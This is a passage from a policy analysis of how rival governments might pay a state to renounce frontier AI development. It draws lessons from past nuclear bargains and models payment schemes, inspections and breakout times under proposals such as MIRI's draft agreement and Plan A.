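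Petrovics counts even a small step back from a weapon as a reversal, so we can't learn from the finding which policies get a state to surrender its latency. Governments may also offer cooperation to the states they expect to accept it and reserve sanctions and bombing for the stubborn ones, which would make coercion look less effective than it is. Petrovics controls for other causes of proliferation, but a government's private judgment of its opponent is hard to measure.

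Whitlark, Mehta and Mattiacci found that the United States was on average more likely to offer cooperation to latent states whose programmes were out in the open. Their example is Japan, which received significant American military and economic help after 1972. Japan was also an ally, so it's hard to know how much of this help was due to its openness. Still, the finding gives some support for an AI agreement that lets a state keep capacity if it declares it.

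### Did states that kept more get less?

Across the five main bargains, the opposite seems to be true.

| Deal | Capacity kept | Breakout time before | Breakout time after | Main payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1994 | Fuel rods, reactor, separation plant | Months | Months | Fuel oil and a promised $4.6 billion in reactors |
| Ukraine, 1994 | Power reactors, know-how, some highly enriched uranium | 12–18 months to control the warheads | Probably years | Reactor fuel, debt relief, several hundred million dollars, assurances |
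| Libya, 2003 | Research reactor, some know-how | Years | Longer | End of US sanctions, diplomatic relations |
| UAE, 2009 | No enrichment or reprocessing | Many years | Unchanged | Access to nuclear technology |
| Iran, 2015 | About 6,100 centrifuges, small stockpile | 2–3 months | About 12 months | Sanctions relief, over $50 billion in usable assets |

North Korea and Iran kept the most capacity and were offered the largest material benefits. The United Arab Emirates kept no sensitive capacity and paid for its own reactors.

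This doesn't refute the participation price, because countries that kept more also had more to begin with. The state in the running example would sign for 78.0 if it kept a twelve-month breakout capacity and for 100 if it kept none. A weaker state whose option was worth 40 would sign for 40 with none. If the stronger state kept its capacity, it would keep more and be paid more than the weaker one, so comparing the two would wrongly suggest that latency raises the price.

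Comparing what the same state was offered for keeping different amounts of capacity is a better test, and it gives the claim more support. In 1994 North Korea was to get far more for dismantling its reactors than for freezing them, and in 2007 far more for disabling its plants than for sealing them. Iran's June 2026 memorandum offered wider sanctions relief than the 2015 deal, plus the reconstruction plan, when Washington wanted Iran to keep much less. But the memorandum was also meant to end a war and reopen the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran had closed to shipping, so nobody can say how much of the $300 billion was for uranium. Iran's programme had also advanced since 2015, and Bas and Coe would expect a later deal to be more generous anyway.

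The payments are hard to compare because the five deals rank differently depending on whether one counts the promised value, the cost to the payer or what the recipient finally received. Sanctions relief may be worth tens of billions to the recipient while costing the payer very little. A power reactor costs the payer billions but is worthless to the recipient unless it is finished. Ukraine's border assurances would have been worth more than all its other compensation if Russia had kept them.

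Pressure distorts the prices too. Libya agreed to disarm nine months after the United States invaded Iraq, and it may have accepted less because its leaders were frightened. The cases also exclude bargains that failed. If payers refused every expensive request from states that wanted to keep a lot of capacity, the completed deals would make latency look cheaper than it is. Five cases are too few to separate all these causes, and a sixth wouldn't help much.

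The record is a little more informative about compliance. Ukraine, Libya and the Emirates have not rebuilt what they gave up, while both deals that left a state with a short or moderate breakout time collapsed. That fits the idea that a state with more latency has a higher compliance price. But the United States was the first to leave the Iran deal, and in the North Korean case each side had complaints about the other, including late oil and delayed reactors. Retained capacity let both countries resume nuclear work quickly, but it was not necessarily the reason the bargains failed.

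### Where AI differs

Governments owned nearly all the nuclear capacity in these bargains, so Libya's government could hand over its centrifuges itself. Frontier AI capacity belongs mostly to companies, which have shareholders, foreign customers and staff who can resign. A government that signed a renunciation would have to either force its companies to stop or give them some of the compensation. Suppose it accepted 78.0 for the state as a whole, but its companies lost 60 and received nothing. The companies would have a strong reason to lobby against the agreement or move their work abroad, and the rival would still face the engineers and chips it had paid to have idled.

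Company ownership also makes it harder to say which country's latency an asset counts toward, because a firm may keep its chips in one country, its model weights in another and its researchers in a third. Uranium in an Iranian tunnel, by contrast, clearly counts toward Iran's.

Nuclear capacity also changed little while the parties kept to their limits. North Korea's fuel rods gained no plutonium while stored in their pool, and Iran's breakout time stayed at roughly a year until Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. Ukraine's warheads were even deteriorating. But an AI breakout can get quicker while everyone complies, as it does in Gan's model. AI negotiators would therefore have to keep revising the limit, whereas nuclear negotiators could set one and then mostly check compliance.

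Libya no longer had its centrifuges once they were in Tennessee, but a government can hand over model weights and keep a copy. The nuclear record is therefore a better guide to bargains over chips than over weights, and it is a poor guide to bargains over know-how, which all of these countries kept.

The nuclear cases may differ most from AI in the parties' starting positions. In each case, the main payer was far more powerful than the recipient and kept its own nuclear arsenal. In AI, the United States and China are both at or near the frontier, and if either held back, it would probably expect the other to do the same. No government has ever been paid to dismantle a nuclear arsenal that it built itself. South Africa, the only country to have dismantled one, did so in secret around 1990 and asked for nothing.

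## Agreement terms that tie benefits to breakout time

Breakout time is a forecast of how fast a state would move if it tried, so nobody can observe it. The two governments would argue over the forecast whenever money depended on it. To require a breakout time of twelve months, negotiators would have to list things that inspectors can check, then agree on how to convert them into months. The 2015 Iran deal did this with centrifuges and kilograms of uranium. An AI agreement could track chips, the computing used in each training run, and access to model weights.

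### What inspectors could count

Chips are the easiest to count. MIRI's draft of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, measures them in units of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. Each party would have 120 days to gather and register its clusters, and would update the register at least every 90 days. Broken and retired chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. That rule would suit a payment formula, because without it a state could be paid for chips it had only moved.

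The count would be least reliable for small clusters. MIRI thinks that intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 chips but that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite hard to find.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and further training of existing models above 10²³. Any run above 10²² would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴, so the limit is slightly below what developers had already used.

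A limit on training runs has little effect on how quickly a state could exceed it, so a state that fully complied could still have a short breakout time. MIRI estimates that 16 H100s would need two years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, so one small hidden cluster is not much of a threat. But at the same speed per chip, a declared data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass the limit in under three hours and reach a hundred times the limit in twelve days.

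Model weights are the hardest to count, because copying them leaves the original in place. MIRI estimated that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above its main limit by mid-2025, and many of those weights were already public. The draft limits how much further anyone can train these models but doesn't try to recall the weights. For future models, an agreement could at least record who has lawful access to the weights.

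Access to weights can matter more than access to chips. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 proposal, advises against publishing frontier weights because a hidden project could start from them. According to *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, the plan's default forecast has only two months between AI that outperforms top human experts and superintelligence. In the running example, a state with a two-month breakout time would have a compliance price of 106.7, while its rival would pay at most 64.5.

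Better training methods would make all three counts outdated. MIRI cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability has fallen threefold each year. If that continued for two years, the 16-chip limit would have to drop below two chips to give the same protection. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, may have saved as much computing as two ordinary years of progress. MIRI would therefore ban research into better methods, and it thinks a ban is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research.

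### How much latency MIRI's draft leaves

MIRI's draft stops frontier training but lets states keep their chips. MIRI concedes that breakout time might then be too short for others to respond. If governments instead scrapped existing chips and dismantled the chip industry, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. With a ten-year breakout time, the state in the running example would sign for 99.9 and its rival would pay up to 154.8, almost the same as with no latency. MIRI chose the more permissive version so that people could keep using existing AI, and it relies on inspections and the will to enforce the rules.

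Members could keep running today's models, and the coalition could exempt work such as medical AI and self-driving cars from the training limits. Members could also buy AI chips from one another with a presumption of approval. MIRI suggests security and access to AI infrastructure as further incentives. States outside the agreement would get no chips and might face sanctions.

Members already have much of this, so it isn't compensation in the sense used here. The threat of losing it makes staying out worse. Suppose export controls and sanctions cut the value of staying out from 100 to 60. A state with a breakout time of twelve months would then sign for 38.0 instead of 78.0, but its compliance price would still be 56.8. Such pressure could lead a state to sign even if it would later do better by cheating.

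### How much latency Plan A leaves

In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the scenario that sets out Plan A, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. They make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. AI Futures Project recommends this plan but doesn't expect governments to follow it.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the project, the two countries would track chips by controlling new production, tracing existing chips through customer records, and moving nearly all of them to licensed data centres that the other side could audit. The plan assumes this would cover 98.5% of chips. A country that secretly trained a dangerous system on the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

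The share of AI computing that a state could hide is uncertain. A comment on the project's follow-up post, *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, quotes the plan's estimate that a competent Chinese effort could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States clear evidence. The post says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects.

The decade applies only to a secret breakout. A government that expelled the auditors would have a large and growing fleet of chips on its own soil, the "dry tinder" that Forethought worries about. Plan A addresses this with "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's computing. Such an agreement therefore has two breakout times, one for secret projects and a much shorter one for open defiance. A payment formula that used only the breakout time for secret projects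 would greatly overstate what the rival was getting.

Countries other than the United States and China would receive data centres on their territory, access to the permitted AIs and a share of the wealth those AIs produced. Astral Codex Ten calls this a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI. That may be true of most countries, but treating the benefits as a gesture would be a poor way to approach a middle power that had a frontier AI company and expected compensation for giving it up.

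### Why a flat payment fails

Neither plan includes a cash price, so the running example supplies one. Suppose the two sides fix the payment at the start and never change it, while the state's stock of chips keeps growing. The table uses the catch-up times from Gan's model as the state's breakout times and assumes that at each date the state still has the full payment to lose.

| Months into the deal | Breakout time (months) | Participation price | Compliance price | Rival's ceiling |
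|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 78.0 | 56.8 | 100.1 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 74.0 | 71.0 | 90.0 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 72.0 | 78.2 | 84.9 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 70.0 | 85.1 | 79.9 |

A payment of 78.0 is enough to get the state to sign, but by month 18 the state does better by cheating. If the two sides split the initial gain evenly, the payment is 89.1. That would keep the state from cheating through month 24, but from about month 13 the rival would be paying more than the promise was worth to it. The flat payment that lasts longest is 82.1, which suits both sides until about month 21.

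After that, no payment is acceptable to both sides. By month 24 the rival would have to pay 85.1 for a promise worth about 80, so the only remedies are better detection, harsher penalties or fewer chips.

In Gan's model, doubling the speed of the state's own research takes four times as much computing, and the stock of chips grows sixteenfold in two years. A cap imposed at month 12 would hold the breakout time at 8.61 months. If the parties waited until month 24, the state would have to give up three-quarters of its chips to get back to 8.61 months, and fifteen-sixteenths to get back to 12 months. Early caps are much easier to accept because they cover chips the state hasn't bought yet.

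The Plan A follow-up post suggests that limits on computing could add more time than this. Its best guess is that a tenfold cut would slow runaway AI progress by a factor of six, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. In Gan's model, the same cut would slow the state's own research by a factor of only about 3.2. The two factors measure somewhat different things, but if the factor of six applied to breakout, the cut would lengthen a two-month breakout time to twelve months and lower the compliance price from 106.7 to 56.8. The post allows for a version of Plan A that relies mainly on limiting computing, partly because such a limit would be easier to enforce than one on algorithms.

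### Paying for a longer breakout time

An indexed payment changes with some measure of breakout time. It should rise when the state lengthens its breakout time. If it rose with the compliance price instead, it would reward the state for buying chips. A state whose breakout time fell from 7.10 months to 5.74 would collect another 6.9.

The running example gives a range for how steep the index can be. Latency is worth 40s to the state and costs the rival 100s, where s is still the chance that a breakout succeeds. An index that deducts some amount between 40s and 100s leaves both sides better off when the state gives up capacity. For example:

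Payment = 120 − 60s

| Breakout time | Payment | State's gain from the deal | Rival's gain from the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 79.8 | 6.6 | 8.2 |
| 12 months | 87.1 | 9.0 | 13.0 |
| 24 months | 101.9 | 14.0 | 23.0 |
| No latency | 120 | 20 | 35 |

The index stops working at breakout times below about 7.1 months, where the payment is less than the compliance price. The agreement would therefore also need a minimum breakout time, perhaps eight months. A state that fell below the minimum would have to give up chips, because lowering its payment would make cheating more attractive.

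A different problem arises if a leaked training method cuts a fully compliant state's breakout time, say from twelve months to eight. The index would reduce the payment from 87.1 to 79.8, while the state's compliance price rose from 56.8 to 73.8. One solution is to base the payment on the chips and weights the state holds, valued by a conversion table that the parties fix in advance. Only the state's own choices would then change the payment, and a leak would instead lower the limit on chips.

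Someone would still have to decide whether a leak mattered. Under MIRI's draft, the head of a technical body could change the training limits or the cluster size immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. Speed matters here, and thirty days is probably long enough for both governments to study the evidence. The veto works less well if one of them is paying, because that government could block any revision that raised its payments. An arbitrator with no stake in the payment would be a better judge of whether a revision was needed.

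### Instalments and escrow

Instalments give the state something to lose by breaking out, but if they are equal, that amount shrinks every month. Suppose the rival pays 100 over 36 months. After a year, the state is still owed 66.7 and its compliance price is 71.0. After two years, it is owed only 33.3 and its compliance price is 85.1. The real gap between the two amounts near the end would be smaller if everyone could resume development at month 36, because a late breakout would then gain the state little. Equal instalments would still be weakest in the middle of the agreement, when the state has already collected much of the money and a breakout could still succeed.

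The rival could instead pay most of the money late. To keep 78.2 at stake at month 18, it could release at most about 22 of the 100 before then. That protects the rival, but the state would have held back for eighteen months in return for only that first part and would have to trust the rival to pay the rest.

Escrow can protect both sides. The rival deposits the full amount with a third party, which releases it on a schedule as long as the state complies. The rival then can't save money by defaulting, and the state forfeits the remaining balance if it breaks out.

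The hard part is deciding what happens when the parties disagree about compliance. If the third party pays unless someone proves a violation, a state that cheats in secret keeps getting paid. If it pays only when inspectors certify compliance, a rival with influence over the inspectors can block payment by delaying the certificate. A reasonable compromise might be to pay small instalments automatically and require a certificate for the large final one. The third party would still have to be independent of both governments, and few banks or countries would be if the payer were the United States or China.

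### Restored sanctions

If the compensation includes lifting sanctions, the agreement can provide for them to return automatically after a violation, as the 2015 Iran deal did for UN sanctions. In the running example, the state already loses 20 in sanctions and lost trade if a breakout fails. If the same penalty also applied to successful breakouts, the compliance price would fall from 140s − 20 to 120s − 20. At month 24, it would be 70.1 instead of 85.1. The rival would pay more than 70.1, so a deal would again be possible.

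This works only if sanctions still hurt a country that has just reached the frontier. AI may have made that country too rich to care, a problem Patell and Guest warn of with other penalties. Other governments would also have to give up trade with a country that had suddenly become a more useful trading partner.

Restoring export controls would do even less, because they only stop new deliveries. If the rival had let the state buy chips for two years as compensation, the state would still have those chips when the controls returned.

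### Notice before leaving

A notice period gives the rival time to prepare for an open breakout. Finke recommends four months, based on the fastest data-centre construction so far and on the assumption that the agreement's training limit is about what one American data centre can do. Four months is cautious, because the fastest build planned for a one-gigawatt site takes twelve months. It would be too long to keep the departing member safe, however, if construction got faster or the limit fell to a level that smaller sites could reach.

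A rival that pays for restraint would want a longer notice period than a member that fears being overtaken by an outsider. Suppose a state with a breakout time of twelve months gave four months' notice and did nothing forbidden until the notice expired. The rival would then have sixteen months to respond. Its ceiling would rise from 100.1 to 110.1, the state's participation price from 78.0 to 82.0, and the joint gain from 22.1 to 28.0.

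A state that planned to cheat wouldn't give notice, so the compliance price wouldn't change. The agreement could encourage states to give notice by making those that didn't forfeit a deposit as well as their future instalments. A state that gave notice would lose only the instalments. If rivals responded equally strongly to both kinds of exit, a breakout attempt by a state with a breakout time of twelve months would be worth 78.8 without notice and 60.9 with four months' notice. These values include the 160 from success and the penalty of 20 for failure. The deposit would have to cover the difference of about 18.

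The parties would also have to agree on what counts as a lawful exit. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw if it cites extraordinary events, but Finke notes that the United Nations doesn't recognise North Korea's withdrawal as legitimate. In an AI agreement, the outcome of such a dispute would decide who got the deposit.

None of the treaties that Finke surveyed sets criteria for ending the whole agreement. The paper recommends a fixed term, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely continue, along with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. The parties could then raise the limit on training compute in steps. But companies that expect the agreement to lapse on a fixed date can spend the last months preparing, which would shorten the state's breakout time just as its remaining payments ran out. Stepwise increases are less abrupt,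 and the payment could fall with each step because the state would regain part of what it gave up.

### Refunds and the Yasuní oil

A refund clause makes the state return the money if it resumes frontier AI development. Ecuador tried a version of this with oil. In 2007 President Rafael Correa offered to leave about 850 million barrels under Yasuní National Park, in the Amazon, if the rest of the world paid $3.6 billion over thirteen years, half of what Ecuador expected to earn from the oil. The United Nations Development Programme ran the fund, and contributors could receive guarantee certificates for the amount they had paid. If Ecuador drilled in that part of the park, it would have to repay them, without interest.

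By August 2013 the fund had received about $13 million, less than half a percent of the target. Correa cancelled the plan and blamed the international community. The state oil company began pumping in 2016. In a 2023 referendum, about 59% of Ecuadorian voters chose to stop drilling there.

The certificates addressed the fear that Ecuador would take the money and drill later. But they were promises from a government that had defaulted on some of its foreign bonds in 2008, and they paid no interest, so in the worst case Ecuador would have had a free loan. Germany had been a promising backer but backed out, partly because its development minister feared that other oil producers would ask for similar payments. The free riding that Harstad describes must also have hurt fundraising, since the whole world would have shared the benefit of unburned oil.

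A refund requirement deters a state from resuming only in proportion to what the state has received. Having to return $13 million did not stop Ecuador from extracting oil worth billions. The plan might have done better if Ecuador had first collected binding pledges and accepted no money until they reached the full price. That would have shown early whether donors would pay that much.

An AI agreement could have a third party hold the refundable money, so that the rival wouldn't have to rely on repayment from a government that had just broken its word. The agreement should also specify which resumptions trigger a refund. If all of them did, including those provoked by the rival's own cheating, a state with a 25% chance of resuming would expect to keep only three-quarters of the payment on average. With a breakout time of twelve months, it would ask for about 104 instead of 78.0. The larger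 payment would cost the rival nothing extra on average if the rival also expected a refund one time in four, but a state that distrusted its rival would reasonably refuse to give a refund when the rival's cheating had provoked the resumption.

### A menu of packages

The rival could let each state pick from a menu that runs from high latency with low pay to low latency with high pay, instead of setting one level of latency for all of them. The index already works as such a menu, since a state could keep a twelve-month capacity and receive 87.1, or give up everything and receive 120.

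The state's choice indicates how likely it is to resume. Keeping latency is worth 160qs to the state, where q is the chance that it will resume, and costs it 60s in lost payment, so it gains by keeping capacity only if q is above 37.5%. A state that puts q at 5% values the twelve-month package at 91.5 and takes the 120 instead, while one that puts q at 50% values the package at 131.0 and keeps its chips.

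States also have innocent reasons to keep capacity, and these are the best argument for offering a menu. For example, a state might have twelve-month capacity that protects it from a hostile neighbour, with that protection worth 40. The state would lose 140 by joining and giving up everything, so it would stay out if the rival offered only full removal for 120. But it would accept the twelve-month package, which is worth 149.1 to it including the value of the latency, and the rival would gain 13.0.

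A state that expects to resume can also claim to have a hostile neighbour. The rival loses 41.9 when a state with a 50% chance of resuming takes the twelve-month package. If such states made up more than about 24% of those choosing the package, the rival would do better to withdraw it. The rival could also ask for evidence of the danger, or offer its own protection and see whether the state became less interested in its chips.

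A state planning to cheat might instead imitate an honest one by taking the package with no latency. This is harmless if the capacity is really gone, because the rival has paid 120 for a promise that the state can't easily break, whatever its intentions. But if the state can hide enough chips for a twelve-month breakout, it collects 120 and keeps latency worth 43.9 to it, which is better than any package on the menu. The highest payment would therefore attract the states that are best at hiding chips, so inspectors should look hardest at the states that claim to have given up the most.

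The rival could also undermine the menu by treating every state that kept capacity as a future enemy, because states would then stop choosing honestly. A state that expected to resume would give up 11.0 by taking the 120, a small loss compared with sanctions or an air strike. The rival would have to commit in advance to honouring each package on its published terms.

### Benefits that add to latency

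Some compensation shortens the recipient's breakout time. Suppose the rival gives the state chips worth 10 for hospitals and universities, and the chips cut the state's breakout time from twelve months to ten. The shorter breakout time adds 2.3 in option value, so the chips are worth 12.3 to the state. It also raises the rival's expected loss from a breakout by 5.8. If the chips cost the rival 10, its total cost is 15.8, and it could have given the state the same value with 12.3 in cash.

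The chips also raise the state's compliance price from 56.8 to 64.9. Since the rival can't easily take them back, they don't increase what the state would lose by cheating. A rival that paid partly in chips might also have to pay more in cash.

MIRI's draft addresses part of this problem. Chip sales between members would normally go ahead, with tracking, but sales of chipmaking equipment would need approval from both the United States and China, which would have to consider the risk that the buyer would withdraw from the agreement or divert the equipment. The distinction makes sense, because a shipment of chips adds a fixed amount to a state's capacity, while a factory keeps adding to it. But a large enough stockpile of chips also matters, and the draft's presumption that chip sales will be approved has no obvious upper limit.

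*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines technology transfer, preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities, and a fairer distribution of economic gains. The first two can conflict when the technology is general-purpose computing. Transfers for a particular use, such as a diagnostic model for hospitals, are safer because a state would struggle to turn them into a frontier programme.

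### Hosted access and ownership

The rival can avoid much of the added latency by keeping the hardware and offering API access or computing time in a data centre abroad. In the example with chips worth 10, hosted computing that cost the rival the same would be better aid if the state valued it at more than about 6.5. A state might value it at less if it feared being cut off during an unrelated dispute.

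Hosted access still gives a state some latency, because the state can train its own model on a strong model's answers, a technique called distillation. It can also use the hosted model to write code and plan experiments for later. The Plan A follow-up post lists finding better ways to limit what a project gains from distillation as an open problem. If access shortened a twelve-month breakout time by one month, the rival would expect to lose 2.8. The rival could reduce this loss by offering a slightly older model, limiting the speed of access and watching for patterns of use that look like distillation. Each restriction also makes the benefit less valuable to an honest user.

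Some arrangements fall between hosting and ownership. Plan A would put audited data centres in other countries, giving them jobs, tax revenue and somewhat more confidence that the service would continue. But a host country can seize a data centre on its territory, so the chips inside should count at least partly towards its latency, even if it has agreed not to touch them.

### Sharing benefits and sharing power

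Sharing benefits makes another country better off without greatly changing its power relative to the provider. Money, medicines and supervised access to a model usually count as benefits. Giving the country a copy of frontier weights, or a veto over how the provider uses its systems, would instead share power, because it changes the balance between them. The line is blurred, since a state with enough money can buy power.

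A country that gives up a promising frontier programme may want some power in return. Subsidised access would do little for a government that feared what its rival might do with superintelligence. MIRI's draft would give the United States and China each a veto over the agreement's main decisions, while other countries could join some discussions if the two invited them. A middle power would mostly receive benefits, and might accept this if it had never expected to reach the frontier.

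The rival is also less willing to give power than anything else. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A attracts China by offering access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and a place near the frontier, and that Washington would probably reject it for the same reasons. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Friedman concludes that verification can't create a deal if one side finds the distribution of benefits unacceptable.

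The running example supports this up to a point. Better inspections raise the rival's ceiling by making a breakout less likely to succeed, but they can't raise it above 155, the value of complete renunciation. If the concessions China wanted cost the United States more than that, even perfect inspections wouldn't help. Whether they would cost that much is a separate question, and Friedman may be underrating how much a government that feared losing control of AI would concede to slow down.

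The rival would give up less by granting some forms of power than others. A copy of the weights strengthens the recipient whatever the rival's intentions are. A veto over the use of frontier AI against the renouncing state takes little from a rival that never meant to attack, and it could matter a great deal to a state that fears one. If the rival refused such a veto but offered generous cash, the renouncing state would have a reason to keep its chips.
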